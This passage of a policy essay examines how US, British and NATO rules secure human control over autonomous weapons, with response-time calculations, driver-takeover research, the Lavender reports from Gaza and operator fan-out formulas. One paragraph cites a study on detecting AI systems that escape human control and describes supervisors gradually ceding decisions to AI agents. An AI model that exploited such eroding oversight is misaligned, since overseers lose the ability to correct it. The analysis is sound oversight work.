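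The rules on the operator's interface are easier to check, because an inspector can test each one at the console. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, for example because it clearly shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. However, a clear procedure can still be too slow, and the directive does not limit how many weapons one operator may supervise.

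The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and procedures. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions. Combatant commanders, the Pentagon's term for its regional and functional commanders, must use each weapon in keeping with its design, testing, certification, operator training and approval.

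This duty on commanders is the best basis in the directive for acting when control lapses. If the Pentagon tested and approved a gun with a trained operator at the console, a crew that runs it unattended is no longer using it as approved. The commander would have to put an operator back, switch to a mode approved for use without one, or stop using the gun. The directive does not state this explicitly. The argument works only if the approval documents state the control requirement, so their drafters should specify the operator's position, the longest permitted response time and the permitted modes.

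Weapons that use AI must also comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The 2023 Political Declaration has a nearly identical provision, also limited to unintended behaviour.

### When a weapon cannot finish an attack as intended

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) of the Department of Defense directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time frame, area and other constraints that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If they cannot, they must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The 2012 version limited only the time frame. Scharre concludes from the newer wording that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

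A loitering munition might be sent to find a radar within a ten-kilometre square in forty minutes. When the time runs out, it must either break off, which amounts to suspending that one engagement, or request its operator's approval to continue, perhaps for another ten minutes. Requesting approval returns a decision to a person, as reduced autonomy does. Designers may build in either response, and the directive does not state when one is better.

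The rule applies when the weapon can no longer keep to its constraints, so a munition that stays inside its square and its forty minutes may satisfy the paragraph completely even if the operator's screen goes dark and control lapses. A force can close this gap in its own orders, because the paragraph also refers to "operational constraints" and a commander could make a working video link one of them. If the link failed, the munition would then have to break off or request operator input, and without a link it could only break off.

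An explicit rule on lost links appeared only in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which has since been superseded. It covered semi-autonomous weapons carried on or integrated with unmanned platforms. If communications degraded or failed, these weapons were not allowed to choose and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. An armed drone that lost contact could finish its attack on a lorry its operator had selected, but could not then choose a second one to attack.

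The clause was one of the conditions a semi-autonomous weapon had to meet to skip the Pentagon's senior review. A design that broke the condition was not banned outright, but it needed approval from senior officials. The clause did not cover weapons designed to be autonomous.

The 2023 directive does not contain the clause, but other provisions preserve much of its effect. A drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. Designers must also minimise the consequences of failure, which the directive defines to include degraded communications and jamming. But an engineer now has to derive the rule from several provisions, and a reviewer could disagree with the result. A control requirement for lost links should therefore state explicitly that the weapon may not select new targets, because the current directive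 does not.

### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

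At the start, they verify the design and the plans for testing. Before fielding, they verify that tests have shown that the interface, procedures and training allow appropriate judgment. They also check that operators have clear procedures for deactivating the system, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, data or use that could cause failures. These checks address whether a stop procedure exists more fully than how quickly it works.

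Four kinds of weapon need no senior review under the Department of Defense directive:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against urgent or massed attacks, and that target equipment only;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against equipment only;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, to equipment.

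A ship's missile-defence gun belongs in the group for vehicles with people in them. It is exempt from senior review only if it is operator-supervised, as the glossary defines that term. If tests show that the operator cannot end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, the gun does not meet the definition and should go to senior review. This follows from the directive, though nobody seems to have stated it explicitly.

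The 2023 revision also widened these exemptions. As Scharre explains, the earlier version required the weapon to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The exemptions now cover a gun that is some distance from the base it defends and connected to it by a network. They also cover a supervised weapon on an uncrewed vessel, even if it isn't responding to an urgent or massed attack. In these cases the override may depend on a communications link, so what the weapon does without the link matters more than it did in 2012. The directive had a clause about this then, but no longer does.

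An approved weapon needs a new review if new algorithms, missions, environments, targets or enemy countermeasures take it substantially outside what the officials approved. A commander would also need specific approval before sending an exempt base-defence weapon out to hunt vehicles.

Some work happens before these reviews or outside them, because formal development begins fairly late (after the preliminary design review for smaller programmes) and the definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts saw the 2023 text as a clarification that imposed no major new limits on development.

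Outsiders also cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. When asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems.

### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the 2012 text, the three approving officials requested the waiver. The newer text replaced "and" with "or", which Scharre takes to mean that any one of them can ask without the others' agreement.

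The waiver removes the requirement that senior officials approve a weapon and verify that it complies with the policy in paragraph 1.2.a of the Department of Defense directive before soldiers receive it. The policy itself still applies, so a weapon fielded under a waiver must allow appropriate human judgment and must break off an attack or request human input when it cannot finish the attack as intended.

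The 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph drops that exception, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services to review the legality of every weapon they acquire or modify. The more serious weakness is that the waiver paragraph sets no expiry date for waivers and requires no substitute safeguards. A force that copied it could reasonably add both. For example, a waiver for a weapon whose override no one has tested might last thirty days and restrict the weapon to an area with no civilians.

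### What is in force in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year. The update is to ensure that the armed forces adopt AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not specify any change to the directive or mention its human-judgment requirement.

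The memorandum requires all AI in the national security agencies to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This definition is broader than the "governable" principle, which covers only unintended behaviour. A system that nobody monitors is not controllable in this sense, even if it works perfectly. The definition doesn't specify who must act or how quickly. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting malfunctions and recovering from them, but none of its published provisions uses the term.

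One provision requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore may not keep its own off switch, and the stop command must belong to the armed forces. Supplier control of this kind was under debate after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons.

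As of early December 2026, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version of the directive, though the Pentagon may have issued a newer one without releasing it. Anyone applying the directive should check the Pentagon's current list of issuances before citing it.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 added a requirement for yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Both provisions require the Pentagon to inform Congress, but neither sets rules for operators or commanders.

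Most opinions on what the update will bring are predictions made in the week after the memorandum. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), suggests that a major change in policy on autonomous warfare could be coming. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties.

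In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) made the stronger claim that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. Later evidence suggests that the requirement remained in force. In June, Bloomberg still described it as current policy, and the President ordered an update to the directive that contains it. A strategy memo can omit a phrase without repealing the directive that contains it. Human Rights Watch may still be right about the direction of policy, because a department that stops repeating a requirement may also stop enforcing it.

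NSPM-11 rescinds the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance", and orders a new governance policy. The rescission covers the framework for AI in national security issued under that memorandum in October 2024. For uses the framework classed as high-impact, agencies had to follow minimum practices such as assessing risks beforehand, testing the system, training its operators, keeping human oversight and monitoring the system in use. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular use, but had to explain in writing why following it would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The waiver is still worth studying as a model because it required a written reason for setting a safeguard aside.

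The Pentagon is trying to approve some weapons faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September 2026 order on counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons would probably count as operator-supervised defence. Reviewers should finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. They may issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and one service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The order does not change the rules on operational use. A reviewer who relies on another service's test of a stop command should still check whether the radio link and the crew's training are the same, because a difference in either could be a material change of this kind.

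The Pentagon is also planning a new command for uncrewed weapons, which should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and may receive "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Directive 3000.09 assigns design, testing and training mainly to the services, and assigns use to the combatant commands. If the new command takes on both roles, it could write a control requirement and also decide whether its own units have met it. An updated directive would then need to specify who checks that the requirement is met.

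### The 2026 targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine describes how the US armed forces decide what to attack, so it applies to the decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 seems to leave out. The Pentagon approved a revised edition in April 2026 but did not publish it, so the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the revised edition and reported on it in June.

A new chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions. It envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter forecasts what the forces may need and does not authorize them to field anything, but it changes what planners are likely to prepare for.

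An absent or distracted officer delays a strike that the officer must start, but lets it go ahead if the software starts it and the officer can only monitor and object. The doctrine also expects AI to shorten the time from detecting a target to firing at it, which would leave the officer less time to decide. A force that adopts such systems therefore needs a tested response time, and a rule that the software waits when the officer does not respond, much more than a force whose officers start every attack.

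The revised doctrine also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations, whatever tools they use. According to NDTV, the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement is hard to apply as a rule because it doesn't define a critical decision, and Directive 3000.09 contains no such guarantee. Scharre notes that the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot have modes with varying levels of autonomy. The official may have meant only newer AI software, which would exclude those older weapons. A press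 statement also doesn't bind operators, and the department can change it without telling anyone.

### British and NATO rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive covers AI across defence, including decision-support software as well as weapons. It relies heavily on making named people responsible, and requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI.

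The British defence ministry's 2022 policy statement calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. British policy can therefore allow a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, provided that the limits suit the context. The American directive can also allow such a weapon, because it requires that an operator be able to intervene only for operator-supervised weapons.

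NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The governability principle closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 version but also calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines.

| Rule | Who must be able to intervene | How fast | What follows if the limits or the control fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Operators of supervised weapons; for other weapons, "appropriate" judgment is enough | Before unacceptable damage, for supervised weapons only | If the weapon cannot finish as intended, it breaks off or asks an operator |
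| British policy statement, 2022 | A live supervisor, or nobody after launch if limits set beforehand are enough | No figure | No stated choice between reduced autonomy and suspension |
| NATO principles, 2021 | No named role | No figure | Steps such as disengagement or deactivation after unintended behaviour |

None of the three rules sets a maximum response time in seconds. That is defensible for rules that must cover everything from a missile-defence gun to a slow underwater vehicle, but the requirements for each weapon must then set the figure. The American rule goes furthest on what must happen when a requirement cannot be met, because it specifies two acceptable responses. None of the three requires a response solely because the operator cannot intervene.

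### Deveraux's proposal

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, written for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, Brennan Deveraux (2026) argues that Directive 3000.09 explains how to get approval to develop an autonomous weapon but gives commanders little guidance on when, where and how to use one. The directive's text supports this criticism, since its provisions for combatant commanders fill about half a page. Deveraux wants the next version of American policy to say much more about how soldiers use these weapons.

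His answer is to define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement, from planning to investigation, and to stop concentrating on what an operator can do after activation. People design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where to use it, so he considers them always in control of it. The framework has four parts:

1. Certification: the people who plan for and use autonomous weapons receive special training and a recorded qualification, under one organisation responsible for the subject.
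2. Authority: a commander may release the weapon after a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful engagement. Deveraux warns against reserving this authority for unnecessarily high levels of command.
3. Restrictions: policy sets some general limits, for example on types of target, and a checklist makes each unit add limits that suit its mission.
4. Accountability: units report and investigate unintended engagements, perhaps through a database like the one the military keeps for aviation mishaps, and share the lessons with developers and trainers.

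Deveraux tests the framework on hunting critical targets, defending against missiles and denying ground to an enemy, all of which have long involved machines that act without direct supervision. His example of denying ground is mines, which support his point that armies have handed over lethal decisions before. Mines also show why control at the planning stage may not be enough. If designing and placing a weapon were always sufficient for control, nobody could ever lose control of one, yet a mine can kill a farmer years after people chose where to lay it.

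The checklist is the most practical part of the proposal, and it could include the requirements that the directive leaves out. A unit could enter the longest acceptable response time, what the weapon will do if its link fails, and the event that obliges the commander to stop using it. Deveraux prefers restrictions tied to the operation because sweeping ones would make the weapons hard to use, and a checklist could set limits for each operation. For example, a two-minute gap in supervision might be acceptable over open sea but not near a road. The proposed reporting system centres on engagements that go wrong, so, like the Geneva draft, it could miss a lapse of control that harmed nobody. Units should have to report those lapses too.

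## Setting the minimum response time

The American, British and NATO rules give no response time in seconds, so a unit would have to calculate one before entering it on Deveraux's checklist. The calculation compares the decision window with the response time. The decision window is the time a person has to decide before intervention can no longer change the outcome, and it depends mostly on the threat, the sensors and the weapon. The response time runs from an alert until the operator's decision takes effect, and it depends mostly on the person, the console and the communications link. If the response time is longer than the decision window, the operator has no control over that decision.

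A requirement needs a minimum time that the system must leave the operator, as well as a maximum time for the command to take effect. Without the minimum, a crew could meet every deadline by pressing the button half a second after each alert, even though nobody can identify a target that quickly.

### Adding up the response time

A response has six steps, and a tester can time each of them.

| Step | What happens | How to time it |
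| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | The operator turns to the alert | From the alert to the operator's first look at it |
| Understanding | The operator works out what the object is and what is near it | From the first look to a correct description of the target |
| Deciding | The operator chooses to attack, hold or ask for help | From the description to a stated choice |
| Acting | The operator enters the command | From the choice to the key press |
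| Link delay | The picture travels to the operator and the command travels back | By comparing clocks at both ends |
| Obeying | The system carries out the command | From receiving the command to firing, stopping or turning away |

Understanding and deciding often overlap, so a tester may have to time them together. The link delay counts in both directions. If the picture reaches the operator two seconds late and the command takes two seconds to get back, the operator loses four seconds of the window. The operator also judges an old picture, since a drone flying at 50 metres per second moves 100 metres in the two seconds before its image appears. Planners can add the machine's delays to the response time or subtract them from the window, but doing both counts the same seconds twice.

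This calculation should use a safer figure than the average response time, such as the time within which operators complete 95 out of 100 decisions. If operators take 12 seconds on average and the window is also 12 seconds, roughly half of their decisions will come too late. Even if the window is long enough for 95 out of 100 decisions, a crew that makes 40 decisions in a night will be late about twice, so a weapon that can do great damage in one shot needs a stricter standard.

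The end of the response window depends on the mode of control. When a person must approve each shot, the window closes once it is too late to hit the threat, and a late answer lets the threat through. When the system fires unless someone stops it, the window closes when it fires or, if the munition can turn away after launch, when it no longer can. If the person responds too late, the system can kill the wrong people. Designers can extend this window by making the weapon wait before it fires.

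### An airfield battery against drones

A hypothetical battery defends an airfield against drones. Software classifies each object and an operator approves each launch. The battery's radar detects the drones at 5 kilometres, they fly at 50 metres per second, and the battery must engage them before they come within 1.5 kilometres. The drones take 70 seconds to cover the 3,500 metres between those two distances. Classification and launch take 15 of those seconds, which leaves 55 for the operator.

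Suppose that each decision takes 12 seconds, from noticing the alert to pressing the button, and that the console is so close to the battery that link delay is negligible. In 55 seconds, one operator can handle four drones that arrive at the same time (55 / 12 = 4.6). If the drones fly at 100 metres per second, they cover the distance in 35 seconds, which leaves the operator 20 seconds, enough for only one drone. Doubling the speed cuts the operator's time by more than half because classification and launch take as long as before.

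| Case | Flight time to 1.5 km | Left for the operator | Drones one operator can handle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m/s, detected at 5 km | 70 s | 55 s | 4 |
| 100 m/s, detected at 5 km | 35 s | 20 s | 1 |
| 50 m/s, but rain cuts detection to 4 km | 50 s | 35 s | 2 |
| 100 m/s, with a better radar that detects at 7 km | 55 s | 40 s | 3 |
| 50 m/s, detected at 5 km, but each decision takes 20 s | 70 s | 55 s | 2 |

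The limit of four drones leaves little margin. The operator reaches the fourth drone at 36 seconds and finishes with it at 48. If one of the four is hard to identify and takes 20 seconds, the last decision comes one second too late. An inspector who checked only the time per decision would see 12 seconds for the fourth drone and miss the 36 seconds before the operator reached it.

One decision, classification and launch together take 27 seconds. A drone faster than about 130 metres per second covers the 3,500 metres in less than that, so the operator cannot approve even a single launch in time. The airfield would have to detect such a drone earlier, speed up some of the steps, or decide in advance when the battery may fire without approval.

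The battery's requirement should therefore state the conditions on which its number depends. It might allow one operator to approve launches against up to four drones at once, provided they fly no faster than 50 metres per second and the radar detects them at 5 kilometres. When rain reduces the radar's range to 4 kilometres, the crew knows that the limit has dropped to two and that a third drone would cause a lapse of control.

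The calculation also shows when a claim that a weapon has to fire at machine speed is weak. Against a single drone flying at 50 metres per second, engineers could make the battery wait 12 seconds before firing so that an operator can object, and it would still have 43 seconds to spare.

### How long people need to take back control

The 12 seconds in the example are an assumption, and a real force would have to measure its own operators' response times. Most of the evidence on how quickly people take back control from automation comes from cars that drive themselves until they prompt the driver to take over. A systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), reports that the mean takeover time ranges across studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averages 2.72 seconds. In one set of 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, the mean for each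 manufacturer fell between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

The longest mean in the review is almost thirty times the shortest, so the average of the means is of little use as a design figure. The review attributes the variation to differences between drivers, driving contexts and takeover scenarios. Many of the studies use simulators, where researchers can control the timing of the request, the traffic, the urgency and the driver's other tasks. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which examines takeovers on real roads, notes that most of the literature reports means. A safety requirement depends on how long the slowest drivers take, which a mean does not show.

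Takeover time alone does not show whether a driver took over safely, so researchers also look at steering, braking, clearance from obstacles and time to collision. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) explains that studies of where drivers look suggest they need additional time after taking control to perceive everything relevant. This is especially hard for someone who was typing or watching a video when the request came.

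*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separates immediate reactions from slower, conscious ones. Drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and switched modes faster. But their awareness added little to explaining takeover time once the researchers had accounted for another measure of the driver's state. Testers of a weapon console should therefore not treat a quick glance or key press as proof that the operator has understood the target. The researchers also asked drivers in a questionnaire whether they had had enough time. A force could ask its operators the same question after each trial, though people who feel they had enough time may still have chosen wrongly.

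These numbers do not transfer directly to weapons, because a weapon operator may need more or less time than a driver. Understanding the situation should take the operator longer. A driver looks at a real road, knows the task from years of practice and can often make things safer by braking, while an operator usually sees the target through a sensor, has to judge whether it is military and may face an enemy who is trying to deceive them. But an operator on watch with a hand near the controls may notice an alert sooner than a driver who is watching a film. The driving studies support the distinction between reacting and understanding, and they show how much conditions matter, but they do not establish how many seconds the operator of a missile battery needs.

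There is little military evidence to fill this gap. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a survey experiment from May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task.

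It is encouraging that future officers can use such advice sensibly under a short deadline. But Kahn and colleagues designed the experiment to compare two groups of people, not to find the shortest safe response time. The cadets were volunteers answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. They had not been watching a screen for six hours, and no one would die if they answered wrongly.

A force can find its own minimum by testing trained operators on the actual console with different time limits and counting correct answers. Suppose they classify 70 percent of drones correctly in 4 seconds, 90 percent in 8, 97 percent in 12 and 98 percent in 20. If the force needs at least 95 percent accuracy, 12 seconds would be a sensible minimum, since another 8 seconds adds only one percentage point. The trials should include alerts late in a watch and objects that are hard to identify, because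 an operator who expects an easy target will answer faster than one in combat.

### A five-second minimum in law

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, proposed that Congress set a single minimum response time for all such weapons. Its "Human in the Loop Delay Minima" would give a person at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission requires it, but they would have to notify Congress, as happens with covert action and some cyber operations. The rule would exclude defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay.

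The group's main reason is that targeting software based on machine learning can make errors with high confidence, and without warning, when conditions differ from its training data. The image recognition in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting program, was trained on pictures of Afghanistan. When the Pentagon used it for Ukraine in 2022, it was not useful until developers added satellite images of that country. An enemy can also cause such errors, for example by altering an object slightly so that the software misidentifies it. A person might notice either kind of error, but only with enough time to look. The group adds that operators under time pressure tend to accept the machine's recommendations.

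Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants commanders to have to justify doing without human approval. A legal minimum response time would make that approval the default. This may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because the current American directive has no such default and the benefit does not depend on whether five is exactly the right number.

The five-second figure itself is less well supported. According to the group, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and the benefit of extra time diminishes after about seven. It cites a 2017 laboratory study of drivers by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter, and a Canadian military report on combat identification. The group describes five seconds as the lower end of what makes human judgement possible, not as the best value.

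It also argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, there is no meaningful difference between automatic and manual modes, because the operator cannot process a recommendation and override it. Those ten seconds presumably include the time the machine takes, whereas the proposed five-second minimum covers only the person's time. Even so, a ten-second engagement could satisfy the proposed law without giving the operator what the group considers real control.

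The proposal leaves several things open for the airfield battery. If four drones arrive together and one five-second period covers them all, the operator has 1.25 seconds for each, so the law would have to grant the time per target. It would also have to specify whether the battery may fire if the operator hasn't answered within five seconds. If it may, an operator who is distracted won't prevent it from firing. And since this battery's operators need 12 seconds to understand a target, a battery that waited only five would comply with the law and still fire before they had understood it.

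The exclusion for defensive systems needs the same care. This air-defence battery has ample time for the delay, although many officials would assume that the exclusion covers it. Classification and launch take 15 seconds, so a five-second delay brings the total to 20, and only a drone faster than 175 metres per second would cover the distance in less time. If the exclusion applies only where any delay is unworkable, as the group proposes, the battery should be exempt against fast missiles but not against slow drones. Congress could write this into the law by requiring a calculation for each weapon and type of threat instead of listing exempt weapons.

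The proposal cites Scharre in response to the objection that human approval slows weapons too much. He wrote that for many applications a person could keep authorising targets without much delay, since nobody has to steer the weapon. In the battery example, this holds at 50 metres per second, but at 130 approval takes too long. That is a good reason to set the minimum response time separately for each weapon and use five seconds only as a lower limit that nobody may go below without a waiver.

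### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In reports on Israel's targeting in Gaza, people who had much longer than five seconds said they still exercised hardly any control. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They described a program, also called Lavender, that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked some 37,000 people as potential targets.

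According to these officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people about two weeks into the war and found the program right in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. A senior officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake. B. said he had "zero added value as a human" apart from stamping his approval. The expected civilian harm still had to be assessed before a strike.

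Twenty seconds is four times the minimum that the American proposal would require. The proposal might not apply to Lavender, because Lavender suggests targets and does not attack them, but B.'s account still suggests that a minimum time could not prevent rubber-stamping. He told Abraham that most of the program's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking that the target was male could not reveal this, however long the check took. If the 90 percent figure held and an officer approved 40 names in a day, about four would not have belonged to a militant group's military wing.

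The officers were also hurrying for a different reason than in the airfield example, since nothing was flying towards them. A strike on a man at home may have to take place before he leaves, but officers could have examined beforehand whether he was a militant. In earlier wars they had cross-checked evidence at length before approving such a target. B. said that superiors constantly pressed for more names, and that on days without enough of them the army attacked people with lower ratings. The army had shortened the time for each decision by demanding more targets, and it could have lengthened that time again.

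The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm. It told Abraham much the same and denied that a kill list existed.

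The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military mostly describes its rules while the officers describe what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the law blog Opinio Juris, tries to reconcile them. The accounts do contradict each other on what the software is. Abraham has some support from footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli commander described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. But the commander was talking about an operation in 2021, and he insisted that people make the final decision.

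Much remains unverified. The 20-second figure comes from one officer, though other sources also said that checking the target's sex was the only human supervision before strikes on suspected junior militants. Nobody outside the military knows how many officers worked this way or for how long. Fortune (2024) and Longreads (2024) repeated the story from the same investigation, so they do not confirm it independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

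Kahn and colleagues go further in a footnote, calling the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect" and citing 2024 reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. That would move responsibility up from the officer at the screen to whoever set the threshold, but it would not protect a civilian rated above it.

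An official who sets a minimum response time does not have to resolve this dispute. A rule that sets only a minimum number of seconds would permit the procedure the officers describe, which is a weakness in the rule even if no one in Gaza followed that procedure.

### What a minimum time can and cannot guarantee

A minimum response time can rule out cases in which nobody could have intervened. If operators need 12 seconds and the weapon fires after 4, no training or interface will give them control. An inspector can establish this from the log without knowing what anyone was thinking. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that enough time is necessary but not sufficient. Operators also need training, an interface that shows the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

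*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders could detect AI systems that have escaped human control, describes a slower kind of failure. As AI agents prove useful, the people who supervise them check their output less critically, lose track of what they have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. A minimum response time does not prevent this, because an operator can let the time pass without examining anything.

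The calculation must include the time it takes to look at evidence. Suppose the battery's operator wants to see each drone through a camera, and the camera needs eight seconds to turn and focus. The time per decision rises from 12 seconds to 20, and one operator can handle two drones instead of four. A force that keeps the limit at four has in effect decided that its operators will approve launches without looking. The evidence must also be good enough to justify the wait. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by Israel's military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer who sees only such data will take extra time and still repeat the program's mistakes.

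People can make the wrong decision even when they have correct evidence. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

An operator's freedom to refuse an attack depends on what happens if they say no or don't respond. If the system attacks when the time runs out, an operator who is still unsure approves the attack by hesitating. If superiors count approvals, a careful officer will look slow. Faster software can relieve or add to this pressure. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war against Iran, Maven gave American commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Commanders can use the time saved to examine each target for longer, or to attack more targets and examine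 each one as briefly as before.

An inspector can use the record of rejected targets to check whether reviewers are catching errors. If sample checks put a program's error rate at 10 percent, reviewers who examine 500 of its targets should reject about 50. If they reject only one, they are missing nearly all of the errors, even if every decision took longer than the minimum response time.

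## Setting the number of systems one operator may supervise

The airfield battery's limit of four slow drones at once assumes a single raid and an attentive operator who knows the job. Over a whole watch, an operator may face a steady stream of alerts from several systems, or hours of silence and then one alert that matters. A force therefore has to set a maximum number of systems per operator. It also has to set a standard of competence, because an operator who cannot identify a drone without the software's help adds little control, however few systems they supervise.

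### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction effort is usually the time the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again.

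Fan-out = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

If a surveillance drone flies well for four minutes without attention and then needs one minute of it, its fan-out is 4/1 + 1 = 5. The operator spends a minute on each of five drones in turn and returns to the first just as its four minutes run out.

Neglect time also depends on where and how people use the machine. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a simple robot that drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock. It needs help more often where obstacles are dense, and less often if it drives slowly. A commander short of operators could likewise slow a system down, though it would then get less done.

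For weapons, "works acceptably" has to mean more than making progress towards a goal. A loitering munition can hold its course while a bus drives into its search area. A control requirement should therefore count as neglect time only the period when the weapon cannot do anything a person might have to stop. That period may last an hour while the munition flies unarmed to its search area, but only seconds once it is armed and searching. One operator might then supervise ten munitions in transit but only one during the search.

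### Queues and lost awareness

The five drones in the example need attention exactly one minute apart. In practice, two will sometimes need it together, and the operator will sometimes fail to notice that one needs it at all. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

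If each drone waits an average of one minute before the operator turns to it, the fan-out falls from 5 to 4/(1 + 1) + 1 = 3.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine of the 12 were active-duty officers or members of an officer training programme. Each person did two half-hour sessions, with 7 unexpected changes of plan in one and 13 in the other. Each had one of four kinds of software support, ranging from a table of text to a program that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

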